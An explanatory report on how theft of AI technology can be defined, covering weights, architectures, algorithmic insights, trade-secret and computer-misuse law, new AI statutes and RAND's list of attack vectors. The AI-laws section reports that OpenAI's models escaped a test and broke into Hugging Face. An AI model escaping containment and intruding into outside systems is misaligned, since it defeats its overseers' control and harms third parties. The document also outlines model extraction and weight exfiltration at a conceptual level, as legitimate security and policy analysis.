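# What counts as theft of AI technology: model weights, architectures and algorithmic insights

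## What can be taken from an AI system

Theft of AI technology means taking, without the holder's permission, what makes an AI system work. This may be the numbers a model has learned, the design of its network, the code and data behind it, or the unpublished know-how of the people who built it. Some people break into a developer's computers, while others work for the developer and carry the material out. Others measure the signals that hardware gives off while a model runs. Still others, using only the public service, send the model many questions and use the answers to work out part of it or to train a new one. People call all of these theft, but the methods yield different things and break different rules, and the word has no single agreed meaning.

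The usual target is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer first designs a neural network, then trains it by running a huge amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Further training turns this raw model into a usable assistant. Customers use the assistant through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it questions and receive answers.

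### Weights and architecture

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced tighter security in May 2025, it called weights "critical numerical parameters" and warned that anyone who obtained them could use its models without the safeguards on its public service. Weights are stored as ordinary files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model, ask it anything and train it further.

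Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to run it, as models with public weights show. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The download page for one of them, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install the serving software and one to start the model. The main obstacle is hardware. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out that even a version with four bits per parameter takes about 1.4 terabytes, more than consumer graphics cards in a single machine can hold. A company or government agency can buy or rent the necessary hardware.

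RAND (2024), the American non-profit research organisation, singled out weights for protection because nearly everything a developer has spent goes into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that someone who already has the weights can run a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The figures are old, but weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to make than to run.

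RAND said that, besides hardware, the holder of weights needs the architecture, meaning the network's kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The description of an architecture can be very short. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the public description of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, summarises a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in about twenty lines, which list its 93 layers, its 896 "experts" (sub-networks, of which 16 work on any one token), its vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and other details. The summary is not quite enough to build from, because one line gives only the name of a mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, which an engineer would need a paper or the code to reproduce.

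Someone who takes an architecture without the weights gets an untrained network, which produces nonsense, but is spared the experiments that led to the design. RAND judged architecture harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it. It also noted that someone with the weights might infer the architecture from their structure. An outsider can sometimes learn parts of a design through a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emission that reveals what a computer is processing.

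### Training code and data

Training code is the software that prepares the data, runs the training across many chips and keeps the training stable. It records the developer's exact choices, including settings that nobody wrote up. Someone who takes the code needs chips to do much with it. If they also have engineers, they can train a comparable model or copy the parts that work better than their own.

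The case for counting training data as something a developer can lose is weaker. RAND observed that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it. The work of selecting and cleaning the data belongs more clearly to the developer, and someone who copies the finished dataset benefits from that work without doing it. Such a dataset can be larger than the model trained on it. GPT-4's training dataset was rumoured to be more than 10 terabytes.

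### Algorithmic insights

Much of what a laboratory knows is not in any one file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. The study sets no threshold for "materially" and leaves each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. That suits a security team making a plan, but gives an outsider, such as a judge, less help in deciding whether a given insight qualifies.

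They sort insights by the stage at which developers use them.

- Training insights concern what to train and how. Examples are the transformer (the attention-based design that most language models use), methods for cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power.
- Post-training insights improve a model after the main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
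- Inference insights concern the running of a finished model. Some make it cheaper, such as quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Others make its answers better, such as prompts that lead it to reason in steps, or surrounding software that lets it use tools.

The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets and finished models, including their weights. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change during training, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. The detailed examples that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give all come from published work, so as general ideas they would no longer qualify, but they illustrate the kind of thing a laboratory might now be keeping secret.

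Information about a model's architecture can be a plain design fact or an algorithmic insight, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Kimi K3's layer count of 93 is a design fact. But Moonshot AI also credits the model's new architecture with roughly 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous Kimi generation, and knowing before anyone else which changes produce such a gain is an insight.

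Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain may equal about eight to ten months of the field's ordinary progress, though it is uncertain whether its measure is comparable with the available estimates of that progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Anthropic's chief executive put the fall in cost at about fourfold a year in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025.

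Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect. Size is how much information the insight contains. One person can memorise a prompt format, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where it is stored, such as in source code, slides, chat logs or someone's memory. Observability is how easily outsiders can detect it from the system's behaviour. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, whereas the idea of a model that reasons before answering became obvious to everyone who used one.

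The same insight often exists in several media. A training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and its developers' memories, and a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to reveal the recipe in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore choose not to match particular protections to particular types of insight.

An insight's worth to a taker also depends on its transferability, or how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. It depends too on its shelf life, the weeks or years it may stay valuable before something better replaces it or another laboratory finds it independently. More valuable insights do not seem to be easier to protect. The attention mechanism in the transformer is among the most consequential ideas in the field, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea of that kind could leak through an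 overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Reasoning traces and behaviour

Customers of a closed model see only its outputs, but these can include more than the final answer. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working out an answer. Providers often hide or summarise this trace, but Moonshot AI's API for Kimi K3 returns the reasoning along with the answer. A developer can use traces much like worked solutions, to train another model to follow the same steps.

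Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers openly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it both as a training technique and as a way to cut running costs. Someone could have stolen the technique before it became public, and it can also be used to copy the capabilities of another developer's model.

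A model's behaviour, meaning what it answers, how well, and in what manner, can also be taken. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) contrasts closed models, which users reach only through a paid API, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. API customers can use a closed model but never hold the model itself. With enough of its answers, however, they may be able to train a functional copy, a model that behaves like the original on some tasks without sharing its weights.

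A model's answers also reveal information about its internals. Before producing each token, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. An API that returns logits or probabilities reveals far more per query than one that returns only text. Model extraction means learning a model's parameters, design or abilities from its answers to queries. In principle, enough answers could reveal the weights themselves, but experiments and mathematical analysis have only partly established how far this works in practice.

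### Terabytes and sentences

These assets differ greatly in size. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring them takes about 27 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second, and about 185 days over one that carries 1 megabit per second.

Real weight files are roughly this large. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the published weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. The model has almost three times as many parameters as the worked example, but its files are smaller because Moonshot AI stores most of the parameters in about four bits each. For K3.1 Pro, which has as many parameters as Kimi K3, 问舟 gives about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

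| What someone sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of 150 characters | 150 bytes | about a ten-millionth of a second | about a thousandth of a second |
| Kimi K3 weights as published | 1.56 terabytes | about 21 minutes | about 144 days |
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | about 27 minutes | about 185 days |
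| Kimi K3.1 Pro at two bytes per parameter | 5.6 terabytes | about 75 minutes | about 519 days |

The right-hand column matters even though data centres have fast lines, because a thief who wants to stay unnoticed cannot use a line's full capacity and the defender can restrict it. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a transfer of this size stands out and security staff have time to stop it, though in 2025 it described these limits as preliminary. Compression makes size less of a protection than the raw figures suggest. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking a small model's weights about sixteenfold with little loss of performance. The same reduction would cut 185 days to about twelve.

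Limits on network traffic can't stop someone from passing on an algorithmic insight that is short enough to say aloud. One of the best-known findings in language-model training, published by Google's DeepMind in 2022, is that a fixed amount of computing power produces a better model when developers train a smaller one on more data than was then usual. Had DeepMind kept this secret, an employee could have revealed it in conversation without sharing any files, although the exact proportions and the evidence for them would have taken longer to convey.

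### A working model or the means to build one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights and stolen insights also give different advantages. Whoever holds the stolen weights can immediately run, adapt and profit from the model without doing any research. A stolen insight produces nothing at first, but it can improve every model the thief builds later. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that obtained the method before it was published would have had no new model to deploy, but could have made each of its later models markedly more useful.

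The advantage depends on the recipient. A training recipe is useful to an organisation with computing power, data and skilled staff. It is of little direct use to anyone else, though a poorly equipped thief might sell it to a better equipped organisation. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard some insights as strategically more valuable than any single model, but insist that an insight's value varies far more from one taker to the next than a model's does.

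The contrast between weights and insights is sound, with two qualifications. First, access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into the model, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so weights are not purely a finished product. Second, stolen weights lose value quickly. If the cost of a given level of capability falls three- or fourfold each year, a competent rival could build an equally good model a year after the theft for a third or a quarter of the original cost. The same progress makes insights less valuable too, but an insight that still works on the next generation of models stays useful longer than the stolen weights.

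### What the owner loses, and what a definition has to settle

Unlike stealing a car, copying a weight file leaves the owner with the original, and the developer can go on serving customers without noticing. The developer loses secrecy and with it exclusivity, because others can now run the model or apply the method on terms the developer did not set. This loss is hard to reverse, since a court can order a rival to delete files but cannot erase what its engineers have learned.

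Security specialists describe the harm as a loss of confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include theft, leakage and unauthorised replication under that heading. This grouping makes sense for defenders, because a secret is lost whether a speaker lets it slip in a conference talk or a spy takes it. But it is too broad to define theft, since a speaker who carelessly reveals a secret has not stolen it.

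A narrower definition has to specify what the taker obtained, how they obtained it, and whose permission they lacked. None of these is enough alone. Possessing an insight does not show theft, because two laboratories may have discovered it independently. Nor does breaking into a network, because the intruder may leave with nothing of value.

An owner can change who has permission to use an asset without changing the asset itself. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI first offered the model through its own applications and API and released the weights later. 问舟 dates the launch to 24 October and the release of the weights to 5 November. Anyone who copied the files from the company's servers between those dates would have taken a secret, but from 5 November they could have downloaded the same files with the company's permission. RAND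 concludes that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. Some restrictions can still apply after publication. The licence for the earlier Kimi K3, as Willison describes it, requires businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before they use the model commercially. A large hosting company that ignored this requirement would be acting without the owner's permission, but it would not be taking a secret.

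Employees raise a different difficulty because their employer has given them access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the phrase "without authorization" to the acquisition, exfiltration (moving data out of the systems where its holder keeps it) or transfer of the insight, regardless of whether the person's login was valid. A researcher who is allowed to read a training recipe and passes it to a competitor acts without authorization, even with a valid login.

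The reading fits insiders well but API customers less neatly. A paying customer also has valid credentials, and the provider itself sends every answer the customer receives. The provider may object if the customer's purpose in collecting those answers is to reconstruct the model or train a competitor to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count model extraction among the ways of attacking a developer. But where the provider has willingly handed over each answer, the case for calling the result theft depends on what the customer agreed to do with the answers, and on whether breaking that agreement has legal consequences beyond those of an ordinary breach of contract.

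## What existing law calls theft

A customer who breaks an ordinary contract can usually be sued for damages and little else. Taking a model counts as theft in a stronger sense only if it breaks a rule that applies whether or not the taker signed anything. American law has two main sets of such rules. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its holder keeps confidential. Computer-misuse law protects computers from unauthorized access, whether or not the information on them is secret.

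### What makes information a trade secret

Two federal acts share one set of definitions, which appear in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made taking trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. A trade secret can be almost any financial, scientific, technical or engineering information, including designs, methods and programs, in any medium or none. It has to meet two conditions:

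- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Unreleased weights easily fit this definition. They are valuable because rivals lack them, and Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic are the kind of measure a court would expect. Because the definition includes potential value, it also covers a model that has not yet earned anything. Publishing the weights ends the protection, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

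Algorithmic insights can also qualify, since the definition names methods and techniques, but they meet the conditions less easily. An idea that every user can see in a model's behaviour is readily discoverable. An idea that has spread through several laboratories may also fail. The 1996 test depended on what the public knew, but Congress changed it in 2016 to depend on what is known to people who could obtain economic value from the information. A training trick that most rival researchers know has therefore probably lost its protection, even if nobody outside the field has heard of it.

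### Misappropriation and improper means

The statutory term for wrongful taking is "misappropriation", which covers acquiring, disclosing and using a secret. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. A hosting company that bought a rival's weight file from a stranger at a suspiciously low price could therefore be liable even if it didn't steal the file itself.

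Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is misappropriation if the person:

- used improper means to learn it;
- knew or had reason to know that it came through someone who had used improper means, or that a duty to keep it secret or limit its use applied to them or to their source; or
- knew or had reason to know, before materially changing their own position, that it was a trade secret and that they had learned it by accident or mistake.

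Under federal law, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic or other espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. State laws vary a little. Virginia's, reproduced in a George Mason University law course, adds using a computer or network without authority, though the federal reference to electronic espionage already covers most hacking.

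Congress also excluded "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from the definition of improper means. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backwards to the process behind it. Independent derivation means discovering the same thing by one's own work. A laboratory that finds a rival's training method through its own experiments may use the method and even publish it, which would destroy the rival's secret.

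Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, but the exclusion does not mention contracts, and its wording does not settle whether it still applies when someone breaks such a licence. Breaking a duty to maintain secrecy is an improper means, but a promise not to take a product apart is not obviously a promise to keep a secret. An owner can argue that the words "any other lawful means" imply that reverse engineering is protected only when it is lawful. Lawyers also dispute how the exclusion applies to someone who reconstructs a model by querying it.

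An owner who wins can recover its actual losses and any further gain the taker made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount. The court can also issue an injunction, but the injunction cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. This makes injunctions less useful to AI developers, whose departing researchers often carry the most valuable insights in their heads.

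### When taking a secret is a crime

Section 1832 of the U.S. Code, headed "Theft of trade secrets", is the nearest thing in federal law to a definition of AI theft. The offender must act knowingly, intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner. The offense includes stealing the secret, obtaining it by deception, copying, downloading or transmitting it without authorization, and receiving it knowing it was stolen. Attempts and conspiracies also count. An individual faces up to ten years in prison.

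The list includes copying, so an act can count as theft even if the owner keeps the original. This removes the most obvious objection to calling the copying of weights theft.

The secret must relate to a product or service that someone uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress adopted this wording in 2012, after a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied source code for Goldman Sachs's trading system. The earlier law covered only products made for or placed in commerce, and the bank used the system internally. The change matters for AI developers, which may run their strongest models in-house for months before selling access, or never sell it.

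An organisation that commits the offence faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research and other costs the organisation avoided. If a company stole a model that would have cost it $200 million to train, roughly the figure RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, the maximum fine would be at least $600 million.

Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers the same acts, but the offender must intend or know that they will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains that prosecutors need not show that the thief knew the owner would be harmed. They must still prove the foreign element beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. The maximum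 sentence rises to fifteen years. A foreign company counts as an instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. Passing weights to an ordinary private competitor abroad is therefore theft of trade secrets rather than economic espionage, unless the thief also intends to benefit that country's government or knows the theft will.

Neither section contains the words "misappropriation" or "improper means", so read literally, the reverse-engineering exclusion applies only to civil suits. A defendant who had analysed a product lawfully would have to argue that no authorization was needed, or that the information was readily discoverable and so never a trade secret. Courts would probably be receptive to these arguments, since it would be odd to imprison someone for conduct that the owner could not sue over.

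The trade-secret provisions reach conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the offence. They also protect employees who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who meets those conditions when giving a regulator internal documents about an unsafe model does not commit theft under these provisions, even if the employment contract forbids the disclosure.

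### Computer misuse and *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American anti-hacking law. Its provision most relevant to copying, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), makes it a crime to obtain information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Protected computers include any that affect interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer on the internet. The information need not be secret. A first offence normally carries up to one year in prison, or five if the offender sought commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

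An outsider who enters a machine they have no right to use commits access without authorization, even if they have an account on another machine. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student with a valid university account, released a self-spreading program that entered computers he had no right to use. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. An engineer who has a login for a developer's email but breaks into the servers that hold its weights is in much the same position.

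The act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, courts disagreed about whether this covered employees who opened files they were allowed to open, but for a purpose their employer forbade.

The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid credentials to look up a licence plate in a police database. He expected about $5,000 for the search from a man who was secretly working with the FBI. Department policy allowed searches only for police work, and Van Buren knew it. A jury convicted him and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3.

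Justice Barrett's majority opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, relied heavily on the word "so". She read it as referring to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that the person has permission to access. Under this clause, a person commits an offence by taking information from a folder that is closed to them, but not by opening a folder they may access for a bad reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals for things like sending personal email from a work computer. The dissenters thought that permission depends on circumstances, as it does in ordinary property law.

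Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the phrase "without authorization" even to a researcher with a valid login who passes on a training recipe. After *Van Buren*, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is narrower. Under it, that researcher commits no crime merely by opening the recipe, and other laws govern what happens to it afterwards. The trade-secret crimes also use the phrase "without authorization", but there it qualifies the copying or transmitting of the secret, so a person authorized to open a file may still lack authorization to send it to anyone.

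The Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract or policy can do so too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that if the act gives legal force to passwords, it should give the same force to cease-and-desist letters. The charging policy in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, dated May 2022, rules out cases that rest solely on a breach of a public web service's terms. It generally requires that code or configuration, rather than a contract, divide the open areas of a computer from the closed ones. But the department does treat further access as unauthorised once someone has received and understood an unambiguous letter withdrawing permission. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and does not stop a company from bringing a civil suit.

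The act lets victims recover for "damage" and "loss", which *Van Buren* read as technological harms such as corrupted files. A developer whose weights someone has copied could claim the cost of investigating the break-in, but would find it harder to claim for its main injury, which is that a competitor now has the model.

### The European directive

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, 2016/943, defines a trade secret similarly. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive deals with civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to member states.

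Its definition of unlawful acquisition is more open-ended than the American list. Accessing or copying files under the holder's control without authorisation is unlawful, including files from which someone could deduce the secret. So is acquiring the secret through any other conduct contrary to "honest commercial practices", a phrase that gives judges considerable discretion. It is also unlawful to use or disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or a contractual limit on its use.

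The directive is also more explicit about reverse engineering. Article 3 permits people to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product if the product is available to the public, or if they lawfully possess it and have no valid legal duty to limit the acquisition. Recital 16, in the explanatory preamble, says reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that national law may restrict such agreements.

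A European contract can therefore take away the freedom to reverse engineer, at least where the product is not public. It is less clear whether a contract can do so for a public product, because the article applies the condition about legal duties only to products in someone's possession, while the recital makes no such distinction. American federal law has no equivalent sentence about contracts, so an owner there has to argue from the general wording on secrecy and lawfulness.

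### What copyright and patents add

Trade-secret protection ends when the information is no longer secret. Copyright would be more durable, because it restricts copying even of published material. It clearly covers training code, which people write, but whether it covers weights is unsettled.

The argument for copyright in model weights is that people select the data, design the network and decide what the training should reward, and that the resulting file tells a computer how to produce an output, much as a program does. The argument against is that an optimisation procedure sets the billions of individual weights, while American courts require a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about an image made by a machine. The expense of training does not establish copyright either, since the Supreme Court held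 in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort without originality does not qualify. The case against copyright seems somewhat stronger for the bare numbers, but the applicant in *Thaler* named the machine as sole author, and developers would describe their own role very differently.

The European Union also has a separate right that protects investment in databases. It may help the owner of a curated training set, but it fits model weights poorly because it covers collections of independent items that people can consult one by one, and a single weight has no meaning on its own.

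The uncertainty over whether copyright covers weights makes it unclear whom an open-weight licence binds. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement before commercial use. If copyright covers the weights, Moonshot AI can enforce that condition against anyone who copies them. If it does not, the licence may bind only those who accepted it as a contract, and a business that got the files from a third party could argue that it never agreed to the terms. Even if copyright does cover weights, it would not stop someone from independently training a model that behaves similarly, since copyright does not protect methods or functions.

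Patents protect inventions, including some machine-learning methods and network designs. Google holds a patent on the transformer. Unlike trade-secret law and copyright, a patent binds even people who invent the same thing independently. But the applicant has to publish the invention, so a developer must choose between patenting an insight and keeping it secret. American courts also reject claims to abstract ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) the federal patent appeals court refused patents that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. Model weights are a list of numbers, which is not itself a patentable process or machine. Patent law also does not distinguish theft from independent work. Someone running stolen weights might infringe a patent on the method they implement, but so might someone who trained their own model with that method.

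### Rules written for AI

The newer AI laws treat the loss of weights mainly as a danger to the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text as passed. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

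Under that wording, a foreign agency could copy a developer's best model and the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt. As a preventive measure, SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both hackers and employees, but does not extend to architectures or algorithmic insights.

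An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, was broader. It listed theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and escape of weights. Any of these counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Unlike most legal texts, the list also separated theft from a developer's own mistake and from a model's escape. The legislature then repealed and replaced the text. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version follows California in covering access, modification or exfiltration that leads to death or bodily injury. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

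Legislators may revise these texts again. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a tougher act after its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, uses "attacks" rather than "theft" in its title.

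The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but the Act's duties are binding. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

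The code's security commitment covers risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and "model theft", without defining the last. Developers set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to withstand. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insiders among suitable measures. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists some of the specific measures, such as preventing the copying of parameters to unmanaged devices, restricting entry to data centres and checking staff backgrounds. The code also treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that developers must report within five days, even if it harmed nobody. This is much closer than California's act to what a security team would call theft.

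### One weight file, taken three ways

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model on a server in the United States. Forty employees can open the file, all of them have signed confidentiality agreements, and the server logs every transfer. The federal statutes then give these results:

| Who takes the file | Civil trade-secret claim | Trade-secret crime | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
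|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker using a stolen password | Yes | Yes, with the required intent | Yes |
| One of the forty employees, who sends it to a rival | Yes | Yes, with the required intent | Probably not |
| A stranger who finds it after the developer puts it on a public server by mistake | Possibly, if the stranger uses or shares it after learning of the mistake | Doubtful | Probably not |

A hacker who copies a model's weights commits misappropriation as soon as the copy is complete, even without running the model or showing it to anyone. Which crimes the hacker has committed depends on intent. Someone who breaks in for the challenge and leaves the file on a disk has committed a computer crime, but probably not theft of trade secrets, because they didn't intend anyone to profit. If they broke in for a foreign intelligence service, they have committed economic espionage.

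The employee may have had lawful access to the file, but transferring it breaches a duty of secrecy. Copying the file to a personal drive could already be a crime, though prosecutors would have to prove what the employee meant to do with it. This is why cases about insiders, such as the prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding and xAI's lawsuits over departing staff, centre on trade secrets. If the employee had used a colleague's password to open a directory they weren't allowed to access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would also apply.

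The public server is the difficult case. Nothing blocked access to the file, so the reasoning in *Van Buren* offers prosecutors little support. The EU's minimum rules on hacking, in Directive 2013/40, likewise require member states to punish unlawful access only where the intruder gets past a security measure. The stranger also used no theft, bribery or deception, which leaves only the clause on accident or mistake. If the developer writes to the stranger the next morning to explain the error and demand deletion, any later use or sharing of the file could be misappropriation. A stranger who had already built a product on the model in good faith could argue that their position had materially changed before the letter arrived.

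The clause also does not specify whose mistake it means. It easily covers someone who finds the file by chance. But someone who scans the internet for badly configured servers finds the file on purpose, even though the developer exposed it by accident. A court would have to decide whether that acquisition was accidental, improper or neither. A European judge could more easily hold that a competitor who knowingly downloaded the file had departed from honest commercial practices.

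All of this assumes the file is still secret. Leaving it exposed for an hour doesn't necessarily mean the developer's precautions were unreasonable, especially if the logs show a single download and the developer acts at once. But if thousands of people have copies by the time the developer notices, trade-secret law no longer protects the file from later downloaders, and the developer's best remaining claim may be its unsettled copyright claim.

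## How security experts list the ways of taking AI technology

A developer's security staff have to prepare for thefts that may never happen, including kinds that nobody has been caught attempting, so they need a list of the routes a thief could take. RAND has produced two detailed lists for AI. Both rest mainly on expert judgement, because public examples of attacks on AI systems are still scarce.

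### Thirty-eight routes to a weight file

Researchers interviewed 32 people for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that singled out weights for protection. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

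The researchers then collected "attack vectors", methods that directly help someone reach or extract a model's weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real digital system, whether or not the target was an AI developer. They also kept several AI-specific attacks without such evidence because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely. They kept a few advanced methods because several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence was secret.

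RAND's study lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, so the list includes distillation, which doesn't require access to the weight file.

To describe who could use each vector, RAND defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
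| OC1 | An amateur | 1, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
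| OC5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Insiders fit this scale badly, because a disgruntled researcher may have no team and no budget. RAND still puts that person in OC3, because a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against a criminal gang, although the two defences only partly overlap.

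### What the scores mean

RAND gave every vector a score from 1 to 5 at each capacity. Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points of the chance of success, from up to 20 per cent at 1 to more than 80 per cent at 5. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. After several rounds and some in-person workshops, the researchers settled on a rough centre of opinion. They disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

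The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring vector in each category to the highest.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
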